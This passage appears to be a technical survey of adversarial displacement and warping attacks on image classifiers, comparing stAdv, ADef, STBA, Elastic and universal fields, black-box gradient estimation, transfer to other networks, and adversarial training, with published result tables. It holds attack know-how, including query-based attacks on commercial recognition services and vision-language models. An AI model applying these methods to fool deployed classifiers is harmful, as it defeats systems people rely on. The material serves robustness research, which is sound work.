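A 30° rotation of a 32 × 32 image moves the average pixel by about 6 pixels. It moves a corner pixel, which is 21.9 pixels from the centre, by 21.9 × 0.518 = 11.3 pixels. The largest displacement in an ADef field averages little more than one pixel on MNIST and about 0.6 pixels on ImageNet.

The three-pixel limit that Alaifari and colleagues set for ADef would allow a rotation of up to 9° on MNIST, but only 0.8° on a 299 × 299 photograph. The smallest rotation in the ImageNet grid is 2°, which moves a corner by 7.4 pixels, and the smallest shift is 12 pixels, so none of the 775 transformations except the unaltered image would count as a success for ADef. The grid also contains no field that thickens a single stroke or bends a single edge, so a network could resist either attack completely and still be vulnerable to the other.

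Sun, Li and Lin tested both kinds of weakness on the same networks. Their displacement attack limits the size of the field instead of using a smoothness penalty. Their whole-image attack has six parameters, which cover scaling and shearing as well as rotation and translation. Averaged over several attack strengths, accuracy on images that each network had classified correctly was:

| Dataset | Training | Displacement field | Whole-image transformation |
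|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 14.36% | 16.70% |
| MNIST | Pixel changes | 38.23% | 12.77% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 9.34% | 57.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixel changes | 72.29% | 18.94% |
| Caltech-256 | Standard | 34.59% | 49.73% |
| Caltech-256 | Pixel changes | 87.96% | 21.71% |

Training on pixel-value changes made every network more robust to displacement fields and less robust to whole-image transformations. Sun and colleagues conclude that there is a fundamental trade-off between resisting pixel changes and resisting rotations. They connect this trade-off to the pixels each network relies on. Networks trained on pixel changes depend on relatively few pixels, mostly along an object's outline, while networks trained on whole-image transformations depend on pixels spread across the picture.

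The CIFAR-10 result is weaker evidence for this trade-off than it looks, because both attacks follow gradients. In experiments by Engstrom and colleagues, the same kind of training roughly halved CIFAR-10 accuracy under a gradient search but raised it slightly under a grid search. The training may have made the gradient search more effective without making the network more vulnerable, although on MNIST the grid search confirmed a loss of robustness. Either way, the training that protected these networks from small local displacements did not protect them from large rotations.

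Sun and colleagues also combined the two attacks, giving each pixel its own displacement on top of a transformation of the whole image. They plotted the loss over the combined parameters and found a much smoother surface than for rotation and translation alone. The smoother surface should make the combined attack easier to optimise, but it doesn't show that the search finds the worst rotation, since the individual displacements could account for most of the attack's effect.

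### Random smooth fields as a baseline

The high success rates of stAdv and ADef could come from the optimisation or from the warping itself. Applying random displacement fields of the same size and smoothness can separate the two effects.

A rough calculation suggests that optimisation matters a great deal. Suppose the gap between two labels closes in proportion to the displacement, as in ADef's linear approximation. Among all fields with the same sum of squared displacements, the best one is proportional to the gradient. A random field of that size is as likely to widen the gap as to close it, and its effect is typically 1/√d of the best field's, where d is the number of parameters. Taking the best of ten random tries improves on this, but not by much when d is large:

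| Parameters | Best of ten random tries, as a share of the best possible effect |
|---|---|
| 3 | 82% |
| 32 (4 × 4 control points) | 27% |
| 2,048 | 3.4% |
| 178,802 | 0.4% |

This holds only for small changes and for parameters on a comparable scale. The rotations in the grid attack are too large for it to apply, but it still explains why a few random tries can work well with three parameters and poorly with thousands. Smoothing a field reduces its effective number of parameters, so random tries should work better with smooth fields than with unsmoothed ones, but less well than with three parameters.

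Large random warps do cause errors. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs at five strengths. One of them, "elastic", stretches or contracts small regions of the image. A network's score on each corruption is its total error over the five strengths, as a percentage of the total for AlexNet, an older network. ResNet-50 scored 85 on elastic warps, its second-worst result, after glass blur. On unaltered images, its error is 55% of AlexNet's.

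These scores imply a lower limit on ResNet-50's actual error. AlexNet gets 43.5% of unaltered images wrong. If elastic warps do not improve AlexNet's accuracy, ResNet-50's average error on warped images must be at least 85% of that, or 37%, which is 13 points above its 23.9% error on unaltered images. But Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their corruptions as ranging from negligible to "pulverizing", so the random fields may be much larger than those of stAdv or ADef.

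Training seems to make networks especially stable to typical smooth warps. In *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021) drew random smooth fields from a maximum-entropy distribution, the most random distribution possible for fields of a given size. They measured how much these fields changed a network's output and divided that by the effect of generic changes to the image. This ratio, R_f, was about 1 before training and fell by several factors of ten in the best architectures. Across 15 architectures on CIFAR-10, the test error was roughly 0.2√R_f, so an error of 5% corresponds to a ratio of about 0.06.

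*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) defines the size of a displacement field by how quickly the displacement varies across the image. A uniform translation therefore has size zero, as it does under stAdv's penalty. But a classifier can be stable to typical fields and still be extremely vulnerable to a few unusual ones, which an optimised attack searches for. *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs* (2018) likewise samples random deformations and does not consider adversarially chosen ones.

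Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) come closer to this comparison in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They built attacks from simulated fog, simulated snow, a striped pattern called Gabor noise, and changes to an image's JPEG encoding. Random versions of all four had little effect on classifiers, but optimised versions caused confident errors, even though the optimised snowflakes were fainter than the random ones.

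Their comparison leaves out Elastic, their version of stAdv, although Elastic would be well suited to it. Elastic limits the size of each component of a displacement field, smooths the field with a Gaussian filter about three pixels wide, and optimises the unsmoothed field. Replacing the optimised field with a random one under the same limit and filter would measure what the gradient contributes. No one appears to have published this test for smooth displacement fields.

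The nearest matched experiment uses transformations of the whole image. For *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, researchers trained a CIFAR-10 network for one extra epoch, meaning one more pass through the training set, on three kinds of image. The random transformations had the same size as the median optimised one, measured along the path of intermediate images. The network's invariance score, which is the average size of the smallest transformation found that changes its label, was:

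| Extra training | Invariance score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.13 |
| Unaltered images | 1.10 |
| Random transformations | 1.55 |
| Optimised transformations | 1.78 |

Optimised transformations were more useful for training than random ones of similar size, which suggests that the optimised ones exposed more of the network's weaknesses. The experiment did not compare how often each kind fooled the original network. These transformations have at most six parameters, so the difference between optimised and random could be larger for displacement fields.

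### Can random queries replace gradients?

Random rotations can replace optimised displacement fields if the attacker accepts any wrong label, does not mind a visible rotation, and faces an undefended network. The grid attack fools a standard CIFAR-10 network on 97% of the images it initially classifies correctly, without using gradients. The rotation need not arouse suspicion, since people often take tilted photographs.

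Ten random tries are much less reliable against a network trained on rotated images. Engstrom and colleagues measured such a network's CIFAR-10 accuracy at 79.9% under ten random tries and 58.9% under the full grid of 775 combinations. If only one combination fools the network on a particular image, ten random choices from the grid will include it 1.3% of the time.

Random queries also give the attacker little control over the new label. A rotated image of a dog may be classified as a different breed on every successful try, but nothing steers the search towards "lorry". Xiao and colleagues reached chosen labels on about 99% of images by following gradients. Keeping the change hard to notice limits the attacker further. When Michaeli and Soudry tried every whole-pixel shift of up to six pixels, the accuracy of an ordinary XCiT-Small fell by only 11 points. An attacker who wants small local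 distortions but has no gradients needs a more elaborate search, such as *Amora* (2019), which builds its displacement fields from patterns learned in advance.

Gradients are not useless for rotations, either. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* introduced ManiFool, a gradient search for the smallest transformation that changes the label, and compared it with Manitest, a nearly exhaustive search, on 1,000 MNIST digits:

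| Transformations | Smallest found by ManiFool | Smallest found by Manitest | ManiFool time | Manitest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.6 s | 2.7 s |
| Rotation and translation | 1.40 | 1.33 | 3.6 s | 23.9 s |
| Rotation, translation and scaling | 1.26 | 1.25 | 3.1 s | 29.5 s |

For rotation and translation, ManiFool's gradient search came within about 5% of the exhaustive search's result in less than a sixth of the time. Engstrom and colleagues' gradient search, by contrast, missed most of the failures that their grid search found. The difference may arise because ManiFool starts from the original image and looks for the nearest failure, whereas their search starts from a random transformation and tries to maximise the loss over a wide range. A nearby failure may be easy to reach even when other peaks in the loss keep the search from reaching the worst one. ManiFool's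 result also comes from a small MNIST network, so it may not apply to the more irregular losses on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Are optimised fields the stronger attack?

If the attacker may use any displacement field, the best field is at least as effective as the best rotation or translation, because every rotation and translation is itself a displacement field. But a gradient search may not find the best field, and a displacement bound or smoothness penalty may rule out large rotations.

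Published success rates on ImageNet are higher for optimised fields. ADef fooled a ResNet-101 on 99.8% of the images it had classified correctly, with an average largest displacement of 0.56 pixels. The grid of rotations up to 30° and shifts up to 24 pixels fooled a ResNet-50 on 59%. The comparison is reasonably fair in that both attacks accepted any wrong label, but the networks differ and only ADef had access to gradients. ADef was less successful in tests by Shao and colleagues, where it left the networks with 11% to 12% accuracy.

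The CIFAR-10 success rates are harder to compare. stAdv succeeded on 99.6% of images against a ResNet-32, and the grid succeeded on 97% against another ResNet. But stAdv had to produce a chosen label, which the grid did not, and it could keep bending an image until the label changed, whereas the grid's transformations had a fixed limit. The difference of under three points is therefore almost no evidence of which attack is stronger.

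Sun and colleagues avoid some of these problems by attacking the same network both ways without a target label. Their undefended CIFAR-10 network was 9% accurate under displacement fields and 57% accurate under whole-image transformations. These figures are hard to compare because the whole-image attack used a gradient search and the limits on the two attacks are in different units. Engstrom and colleagues measured a similar 63% under a gradient search on CIFAR-10, but their grid search reduced the same network's accuracy to 2.8%. A grid search on Sun and colleagues' network could therefore have made the whole-image attack the stronger one.

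## Displacement attacks without the target model's gradients

An attacker who cannot compute the target's gradients can estimate them from the model's scores, compute a displacement field on a surrogate model, or use one field on every image. Trying ten random rotations and translations takes less computation than any of these, but it cannot make the small local bends that stAdv and ADef produce.

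### What one gradient costs in queries

The simplest way to estimate a gradient is to change one parameter at a time. For each parameter, the attacker submits one image with the parameter raised by a small amount h and another with it lowered by h, then divides the difference in loss by 2h. Suppose displacing a pixel by t makes the loss 3 − 2t + 5t², so the true slope at t = 0 is −2. With h = 0.1, the two losses are 2.85 and 3.25, and the estimate is −0.4 / 0.2 = −2. Comparing the raised version with the unaltered image would take fewer queries but give an estimate of −1.5.

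A displacement field for a 32 × 32 image has 2,048 parameters, so one gradient takes 4,096 queries. ADef usually needs at least four steps, which would bring the total above 16,000. A 4 × 4 grid of control points has only 32 parameters, so one gradient takes 64 queries.

A coarse grid of control points limits what the field can do. In a 32 × 32 image the points are 8 to 10 pixels apart, so the field can hardly move the two sides of a thin pen stroke in opposite directions. Such a grid can still fool a network. In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) optimised only nine control points on radar images of vehicles and fooled eight networks on an average of 78.6% of images. They used the networks' gradients, but estimating a gradient for the 18 parameters would take only 36 queries. The distortion was large, with an average LPIPS of 0.29, although LPIPS is calibrated on ordinary photographs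 and may be less meaningful for radar images.

Simple search spaces also help black-box attacks that don't move pixels. *STROKE* (2026) covers small parts of a photograph with simple shapes and reports high success with few queries against convolutional networks and transformers.

### Random directions and their noise

An attacker can keep all 2,048 parameters and still use far fewer queries by changing them all at once. The attacker draws a random field ε, with each component from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and measures the slope of the loss along it. If g is the true gradient, this slope is g · ε. Multiplying it by ε gives a rough estimate of g, and averaging over n random fields gives

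ĝ = (1/n) Σ_k (g · ε_k) ε_k

This estimate is correct on average because the components of ε are independent, so their cross terms average to zero. Any single estimate, however, contains errors in directions unrelated to g. With d parameters and n random fields, the error is typically √((d + 1)/n) times as long as g, or about 14 times as long for 2,048 parameters and ten fields.

The last column below gives the approximate cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients. This is also the approximate reduction in loss from a small step along the estimate, as a fraction of the reduction from an equally long step along the true gradient.

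| Field | Parameters | Queries, one parameter at a time | Alignment with ten random fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 control points | 32 | 64 | 0.48 |
| Every pixel, 32 × 32 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 0.07 |
| Every pixel, 299 × 299 | 178,802 | 357,604 | 0.007 |

For the 32 × 32 image, a step based on ten random fields lowers the loss only 7% as much as an exact step. But it takes 20 queries instead of 4,096, so it lowers the loss about 14 times as much per query. For the same number of queries, many rough steps therefore lower the loss more than one accurate step, as long as each is small.

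The error also makes the image look worse. Neighbouring components of ε are independent, so the part of each step due to error moves neighbouring pixels in unrelated directions and makes the displacement field rough.

### How STBA searches

*STBA* (Liu, Lam and colleagues, 2024) builds a black-box displacement attack from random fields of this kind. The attack needs the classifier's scores, not just its predicted label, and succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. It estimates gradients in the same way as *AdvFlow* (2020), a black-box attack that alters an image's representation inside a generative model.

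STBA moves only the fine detail. It blurs the image x with a 3 × 3 Gaussian filter to get a low-frequency part, x_low, and subtracts this from the image to get the high-frequency part, x_high. It then warps x_high and adds x_low back unchanged:

x_adv(p) = x_low(p) + x_high(p + f(p))

Take a sharp edge and a blur with weights ¼, ½ and ¼, and let every pixel read its high-frequency value from one pixel to the left:

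| | Pixel values |
|---|---|
| Original | 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 |
| Low-frequency part | 0 0 0 0.25 0.75 1 1 1 |
| High-frequency part | 0 0 0 −0.25 0.25 0 0 0 |
| High-frequency part, displaced | 0 0 0 0 −0.25 0.25 0 0 |
| Result | 0 0 0 0.25 0.5 1.25 1 1 |

In this example, an ordinary warp would change one pixel by 1, whereas STBA changes three pixels by at most 0.5 each, because it moves only the edge's sharp detail and leaves the blurred edge in place. STBA also raises one value above 1, which an ordinary warp can't do, so the result may need clipping.

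STBA keeps a current field μ and draws ten random fields around it at each step. It queries the classifier with the ten resulting images and standardises the losses by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. It then weights each random change by its standardised loss, averages the ten weighted changes, and moves μ in the opposite direction, away from changes that gave above-average losses. Comparing each loss with the average replaces the second query per random field, so a step takes ten queries instead of 20. A budget of 1,000 queries allows about 100 steps.

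STBA's loss combines the logit margin with stAdv's smoothness penalty, weighted by 5. The penalty depends only on the field, so an attacker could compute its gradient exactly without any queries. STBA instead adds the penalty to the loss before estimating the gradient, so random variation in the penalty adds to the noise in the estimate.

STBA also limits each component of the displacement. The limit starts at 0.1 and rises during the search, and the attack stops at its first success, so images that are easy to attack should need only small displacements. Liu and colleagues don't give the final limit, so their success rates, like stAdv's, don't show how far the pixels had to move.

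### Success on ordinary networks

Liu and colleagues tested STBA on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet photographs and STL-10, a set of 96 × 96 photographs in ten classes. They compared it with six other black-box attacks. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10 with at most 1,000 queries per image:

| Network | STBA | Square Attack | AdvFlow | DifAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 99.64% | 90.27% | 64.71% | 96.89% |
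| ResNet-56 | 100.00% | 97.14% | 69.19% | 99.13% |
| MobileNetV2 | 99.97% | 98.99% | 79.46% | 99.58% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 99.86% | 99.56% | 65.78% | 97.12% |

Square Attack changes pixel values in random squares, and DifAttack also uses a surrogate model. With 10,000 queries, STBA succeeded on every image and these three baselines on at least 97%, so the methods differ mainly in how many queries they need.

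On ImageNet, STBA succeeded on 96% to 99.5% of images with 1,000 queries. The baselines' ImageNet results are less reliable, because two of the baselines have four success rates identical to their STL-10 ones, probably through a copying error.

In a separate test on VGG-19, the attack averaged 142 queries on CIFAR-10 and 205 on ImageNet. If the gradient stayed constant, 142 random fields would give an alignment with the true gradient of only about 0.25 on CIFAR-10, and 205 would give less than 0.05 on a photograph. Most of the movement in a successful field is therefore probably noise, though noise is hardly visible in flat regions. This fits the "jagged distortion" that Liu and colleagues report in some images and attribute to the difficulty of estimating the gradient. They did not compare these fields with random ones of the same size.

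The test also compared moving the high-frequency part with moving the low-frequency part:

| Dataset | Success, high-frequency part | Success, low-frequency part |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 31.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.6% | 48.1% |
| STL-10 | 99.1% | 43.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.5% | 27.7% |

Blurring reduces the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels, so displacing the low-frequency part changes the pixels less. The comparison shows that STBA depends on fine detail, but Liu and colleagues did not try moving the whole image, so we can't tell from it whether separating the two parts is better.

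### Success on adversarially trained networks

The gap between STBA and the other attacks is much larger on networks that had undergone adversarial training on pixel-value changes. AdvFlow was the strongest of the baselines on all four CIFAR-10 networks:

| Defence | STBA, 1,000 queries | AdvFlow, 1,000 queries | STBA, 10,000 queries | AdvFlow, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 67.30% | 36.24% | 98.24% | 58.60% |
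| Wang and colleagues' training | 61.53% | 33.58% | 93.27% | 54.82% |
| Zhang and colleagues' training | 78.67% | 43.17% | 98.14% | 63.84% |
| Fast adversarial training | 80.12% | 50.39% | 96.83% | 72.88% |

AdvFlow and three of the other baselines could not change any pixel value by more than 0.05, and these networks had been trained to resist changes of that kind. STBA had no such limit, and moving a sharp edge by a fraction of a pixel can change a value by much more than 0.05. The comparison therefore reflects the different limits on the attacks as much as their use of queries, so it doesn't show that STBA has the better search method.

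STBA's images were closer to the originals in ℓ2 distance. On ImageNet, their typical root-mean-square change was 0.014, compared with 0.022 for AdvFlow and 0.049 for Square Attack, calculated from the reported signal-to-noise ratios. STBA seems to make larger changes to fewer pixels. AdvFlow did slightly better on LPIPS, at 0.0135 against 0.0162. Liu and colleagues don't report image quality separately for the adversarially trained networks, where the search runs longer and its displacement limit rises further.

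STBA also didn't outperform its rivals in every comparison on these networks, contrary to Liu and colleagues' summary. On one STL-10 network with 1,000 queries, STBA succeeded on 61.58% of images and a rival attack on 79.04%.

### Fields carried over from another network

An attacker can compute a field on a surrogate model without querying the target. The field may fail on the target, however, because stAdv with κ = 0 and ADef both stop close to the surrogate's decision boundary, and the target's boundary may be further away. An attacker who expects to transfer the image would do better to continue the attack after the surrogate's label changes, for example by setting a positive κ in stAdv.

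There are few clean measurements of how well displacement attacks work without the target model's gradients. stAdv's success rates of 28% to 50% on defended networks may be an early example, but it is unclear which networks Xiao and colleagues took the gradients from.

Liu and colleagues measured transfer more directly. They took images that STBA had produced by querying one network and showed them to others, counting only images that all the networks had originally classified correctly and that fooled the source network. These are the highest transfer rates between any two networks, with NPAttack, one of the pixel-value baselines, for comparison:

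| Dataset | STBA | NPAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 74% | 66% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83% | 84% |
| STL-10 | 57% | 47% |
| ImageNet | 73% | 26% |

An attacker who doesn't know which surrogate resembles the target will probably do worse than these best cases. Images made against adversarially trained networks transferred better than others, perhaps because those networks are harder to fool, so fooling them required distorting the images more.

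Liu and colleagues also submitted one attacked photograph, made against a ResNet-152, to three commercial image-recognition services in March 2024. All three changed their lists of likely labels. Baidu's top label, for instance, went from "building" to "street", which could be a reasonable description of the scene. One image is too few to estimate a success rate, and the changed labels don't show that the services made a serious error.

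*AdvFlow* points out that transfer matters less to an attacker who can query the target, because the attacker can rerun the search on the new model. Attacks that need gradients rely on transfer more, because it is their only way to fool a model whose gradients are hidden.

### One field for every image

A universal attack computes one change in advance and applies it to every image. *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2020) extended this idea to displacement fields by training a generator network to produce one displacement field and one noise pattern that together change the labels of as many images as possible. Training uses the target's gradients, but afterwards the attacker can alter new images without gradients or queries.

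A universal field cannot adapt to the edges in a particular image. The same displacement might thicken a stroke in one picture and move a patch of empty sky in another, so the field has to rely on effects that many images share.

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues limited the root mean square of the differences between neighbouring displacements to 0.1. They treat this as a limit on every pixel, but individual pixels can exceed a limit on an average. If displacements are in pixels, a single pixel in a 32 × 32 image could move 2.3 pixels away from its neighbours. The limit also doesn't restrict translation. The generator produces only positive displacements, so every field includes some shift of the whole picture, which could account for part of the attack's success.

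Their tables give success rates for noise alone and for noise with a field:

| Dataset and network | Noise up to 0.04 | Noise up to 0.03, with field | Noise up to 0.04, with field |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 84.25% | 86.86% | 89.59% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet101 | 88.58% | 89.45% | 89.56% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 89.23% | 90.09% | 90.09% |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 97.06% | 98.25% | 98.47% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 94.80% | 97.00% | 99.24% |
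| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 95.15% | 96.74% | 99.03% |
| ImageNet, GoogLeNet | 90.60% | 94.42% | 97.82% |

At the same noise level, adding the field raised success by about 1 to 7 percentage points. The noise alone already fooled the network on most images, so these figures are weak evidence of what a universal field can do alone. Plots of the field without noise show success rising with the limit, but the tables don't include that case. The success rates also count any changed prediction, even on images the network had already misclassified.

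An attacker without the target's gradients could compute a universal change on one network and use it against another. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues tested this on four ImageNet networks with a combined attack that used both the field and the weaker noise. The average fooling rate over all 12 pairs of different networks was 69.7%, with individual pairs ranging from 32% to 94%, compared with an average of 96.6% when source and target were the same. Their table's caption and their text are inconsistent about which network was the source and which the target, but this does not affect the averages.

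### Warping that helps added noise transfer

Some attacks warp images while computing a pixel-value attack, but the final image contains only added noise. Noise computed on a surrogate often depends on that model's particular features. To reduce this dependence, the attacker makes several randomly transformed copies of the image at each step and averages their gradients. Liang and Pun (2026), in *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks*, give the general form:

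ḡ = (1/N) Σ_i ∇ loss(F(T_i(x_adv)), y)

F is the surrogate model, y is the correct label, and each T_i is a random transformation. The attacker combines ḡ with the gradients from earlier steps and changes each pixel's value by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. The transformations only help to choose these pixel changes. DeCoWA, for example, uses random warps this way, whereas SRAW optimises the warp and uses the warped image as the attack.

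Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, compared several transformations for this purpose. They computed noise of up to 16/255 on a ResNet-50 and tested it on ConViT, a transformer:

| Transformation of the copies | Success on ConViT |
|---|---|
| None | 13.7% |
| Elastic warp | 23.0% |
| Smooth warp from nine control points | 37.5% |
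| Affine (rotation, scaling, shearing and translation) | 41.3% |
| Perspective change | 49.3% |

The elastic warp used a random displacement field smoothed by averaging. It helped, but much less than a perspective change, which simulates moving the camera. The ranking was the same on average across eight networks, even after Liang and colleagues tuned the strength of each alternative. They suggest that perspective changes keep straight lines straight, while elastic warps distort objects and make the gradients less reliable. DeCoWA's more elaborate warping reached 41.1% on ConViT, so the design of the warp matters too. These results don't show that elastic warping is a weak attack in its own right, because no warp appears in the final image.

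Liang and colleagues also tried their noise on vision-language models, asking each to name the main object in 100 attacked photographs. With their perspective method alone, GPT-4o missed the correct label on 58% of them and Claude 3.5 on 76%. They give no miss rate for the unaltered photographs, so the attack may not have caused all of these misses. Both models are now several generations old.

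## Displacement attacks against models trained to be robust

Most methods for making a classifier robust prepare it for changes in pixel values. How well such a classifier resists displacement depends on how far the pixels may move, so a fair test needs an attack with adjustable strength. stAdv doesn't bound displacement, but Kang and colleagues' version of it, Elastic, has an adjustable bound.

### The Elastic attack

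The attacker optimises an unsmoothed field W, with every component between −ε and ε pixels, and the Gaussian filter smooths it into the field V that warps the image. For 224 × 224 photographs, the filter covers 25 × 25 pixels and has a standard deviation of about three pixels.

Each component of V is a weighted average of components of W, so it can't exceed ε either. The filter also limits how much each component can change between neighbouring pixels. The change is largest where W jumps from −ε to ε, and for this filter it is at most 2ε/(3√(2π)), or about 0.27ε. This limit is 0.53 pixels when ε = 2, but more than four pixels when ε = 16, which is enough to fold parts of the image over each other.

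The attacker can move a region by close to ε only if nearly all the raw entries around it point in the same direction. This may be why Elastic is harder to optimise than the other attacks Kang and colleagues used in training. They used 30 gradient steps per image for Elastic and ten for the others.

### How ImageNet-UA scores a model

Elastic is part of ImageNet-UA, which tests how well models resist attacks they were not trained against. Kang and colleagues adversarially trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes against eight attacks at various strengths: ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 pixel changes, Elastic, and their JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor attacks. They then ran the attacks on the networks with full gradients, 200 steps and a random wrong label as the target.

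A raw accuracy is hard to interpret when one attack is much stronger than another. ImageNet-UA therefore compares a network with the best accuracy that adversarial training against the same attack achieved:

score = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at six strengths) / (sum of the best accuracies at those strengths)

These are the six strengths and best accuracies for Elastic, with a made-up network for comparison:

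| ε in pixels | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy from training on Elastic | 85.9% | 83.2% | 78.1% | 75.6% | 57.0% | 22.5% |
| Made-up network | 80% | 70% | 30% | 10% | 2% | 0% |

The best accuracies add up to 402.3 and the network's to 192, so its score is 48. The network would have looked robust if tested only at ε = 0.25 and defenceless if tested only at ε = 8.

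### Robust to small warps but not to large ones

Kang and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained on ℓ2 pixel changes resisted small Elastic warps well but failed against large ones. The pixel changes used in training were substantial, since the ℓ2 bound of 9,600 allowed a root-mean-square change of about 25 levels out of 255 across all pixel values.

The size of the pixel changes that a warp causes may explain the result. Suppose a photograph contains one vertical edge between pure black and pure white, running its full height of 224 pixels. Moving the edge sideways has these ℓ2 sizes:

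| Edge moves by | ℓ2 size of the change |
|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 6,610 |
| 2 pixels | 9,348 |
| 3 pixels | 11,450 |

The first two are within the bound that the network trained on, and the third is outside it. A small warp may therefore be a pixel change of a size the network saw in training, while a larger one changes the image more than the network has learned to tolerate.

Training against larger pixel changes does not solve the problem of displacement attacks. When Kang and colleagues raised the ℓ∞ training bound from 4 to 32 levels, the score against ℓ∞ attacks rose from 72 to 88, but the average score against six other attacks, including Elastic, fell from 42 to 32.

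Models can gain some protection without adversarial training. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 24.9 against Elastic, and one trained with AugMix, which mixes simple random alterations of each image, scored 38.8. This corresponds to a rise in average accuracy over the six attack strengths from about 17% to 26%. AugMix also slightly raised accuracy on unattacked images. Pretraining a larger network on about a billion images raised its Elastic score by only three points.

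### stAdv with the defended network's gradients

Xiao and colleagues did not make clear whether they computed their stAdv images on the defended networks. In *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) attacked each defended network using its own gradients. They combined stAdv with ℓ∞ pixel changes of up to 8/255 and with a recolouring attack, which maps every colour in the image to a slightly different one. The combined attack applies the three changes in turn and optimises all their parameters together.

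These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Training | No attack | Pixel changes | stAdv | All three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.2% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Pixel changes | 84.8% | 30.6% | 16.0% | 2.2% |
| stAdv | 82.7% | 0.5% | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| stAdv and pixel changes | 82.1% | 35.4% | 21.9% | 4.1% |
| All three attacks | 88.9% | 7.3% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| TRADES | 84.4% | 53.6% | 26.6% | 5.7% |

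TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against accuracy on attacked ones. A network trained with TRADES only on changes to pixel values resisted stAdv as well as a network trained on stAdv itself. The comparison may not be fair, because the TRADES network in Laidlaw and Feizi's example images is a Wide ResNet, while their other networks are the much smaller ResNet-32.

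Training on the combined attack seems to have failed for the network in the fifth row, which was only 3.6% accurate against that same attack. It was also only 3.5% accurate under stAdv alone, far below the 26.2% from training on stAdv, and it lost little accuracy on clean images. Half of each training batch was unattacked, so a small network that couldn't learn to resist the combined attack may mostly have learned to classify the clean half. The result doesn't show that a larger network or a better training method would fail too.

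*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* reports lower accuracies under stAdv for networks trained on pixel changes. It used ResNet-50 networks on both CIFAR-10 and the 100 ImageNet classes:

| Training | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, stAdv | ImageNet-100, no attack | ImageNet-100, stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.8% | 0.0% | 89.1% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ pixel changes | 86.8% | 4.8% | 81.7% | 4.6% |
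| ℓ2 pixel changes | 85.0% | 7.8% | 75.3% | 22.8% |
| stAdv | 86.2% | 53.9% | 77.1% | 65.3% |

On CIFAR-10, stAdv fooled the ℓ∞-trained network on about 94% of the images that the network had classified correctly. Xiao and colleagues had success rates of 28% to 50% on defended networks. Their attacks had to produce a chosen label, so the figures are not directly comparable, but an attacker with the defended network's gradients can clearly do much better than those rates suggest.

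Of these four options, training on stAdv protected best against stAdv, but it lowered clean accuracy by 9 to 12 points and gave almost no protection against other attacks. The CIFAR-10 network trained on stAdv was 0.1% accurate under ℓ∞ pixel changes.

### Training on displacement and pixel changes together

An obvious remedy is to train on both attacks. Kang and colleagues attacked each training image once with ℓ∞ pixel changes and once with Elastic, then trained on whichever version had the higher loss:

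| Training | Score against ℓ∞ | Score against Elastic |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic, ε = 2 | 37 | 68 |
| Elastic, ε = 4 | 36 | 81 |
| Elastic, ε = 8 | 31 | 91 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 4, and Elastic, ε = 2 | 68 | 63 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 8, and Elastic, ε = 4 | 35 | 65 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 16, and Elastic, ε = 8 | 69 | 43 |

Joint training always gave a lower Elastic score than training on Elastic alone at the same strength, and at the highest strength the score was less than half as high. Training on whichever attack gives the higher loss is risky when one attack is much stronger, because the network then sees little of the weaker one. Sun and colleagues found that as they strengthened the pixel-value attack in this kind of training, the network became nearly indistinguishable from one trained on pixel changes alone.

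Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Joint Adversarial Training*, instead apply both changes to the same image, first warping it with a displacement field and then adding a small amount to each pixel value. The field has a displacement bound δ of 0.3 pixels, about 1% of the width of a CIFAR-10 image, and no smoothness penalty.

Each step of the attack makes two passes through the network. The first updates the displacement field by scaling each pixel's displacement gradient to length 1, so that (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8), and moving the displacement a fixed distance in that direction. The attack then caps the displacement's length at 0.3 pixels. The second pass computes a new gradient on the newly warped image and updates the changes added to the pixel values. Updating both the field and the pixel changes from a single pass worked much worse in training, probably because pixel changes chosen for the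 old warp may not suit the new one.

Zhang and Wang trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10. "Displacement" here means a field within the 0.3-pixel bound:

| Training | No attack | Pixel changes | Displacement | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Pixel changes, several steps | 85.7% | 44.9% | 45.6% | 11.6% |
| Displacement, several steps | 91.0% | 18.7% | 70.8% | 13.4% |
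| Joint, several steps | 76.4% | 50.4% | 60.2% | 29.6% |
| Joint, one step | 92.1% | 64.0% | 68.0% | 53.1% |

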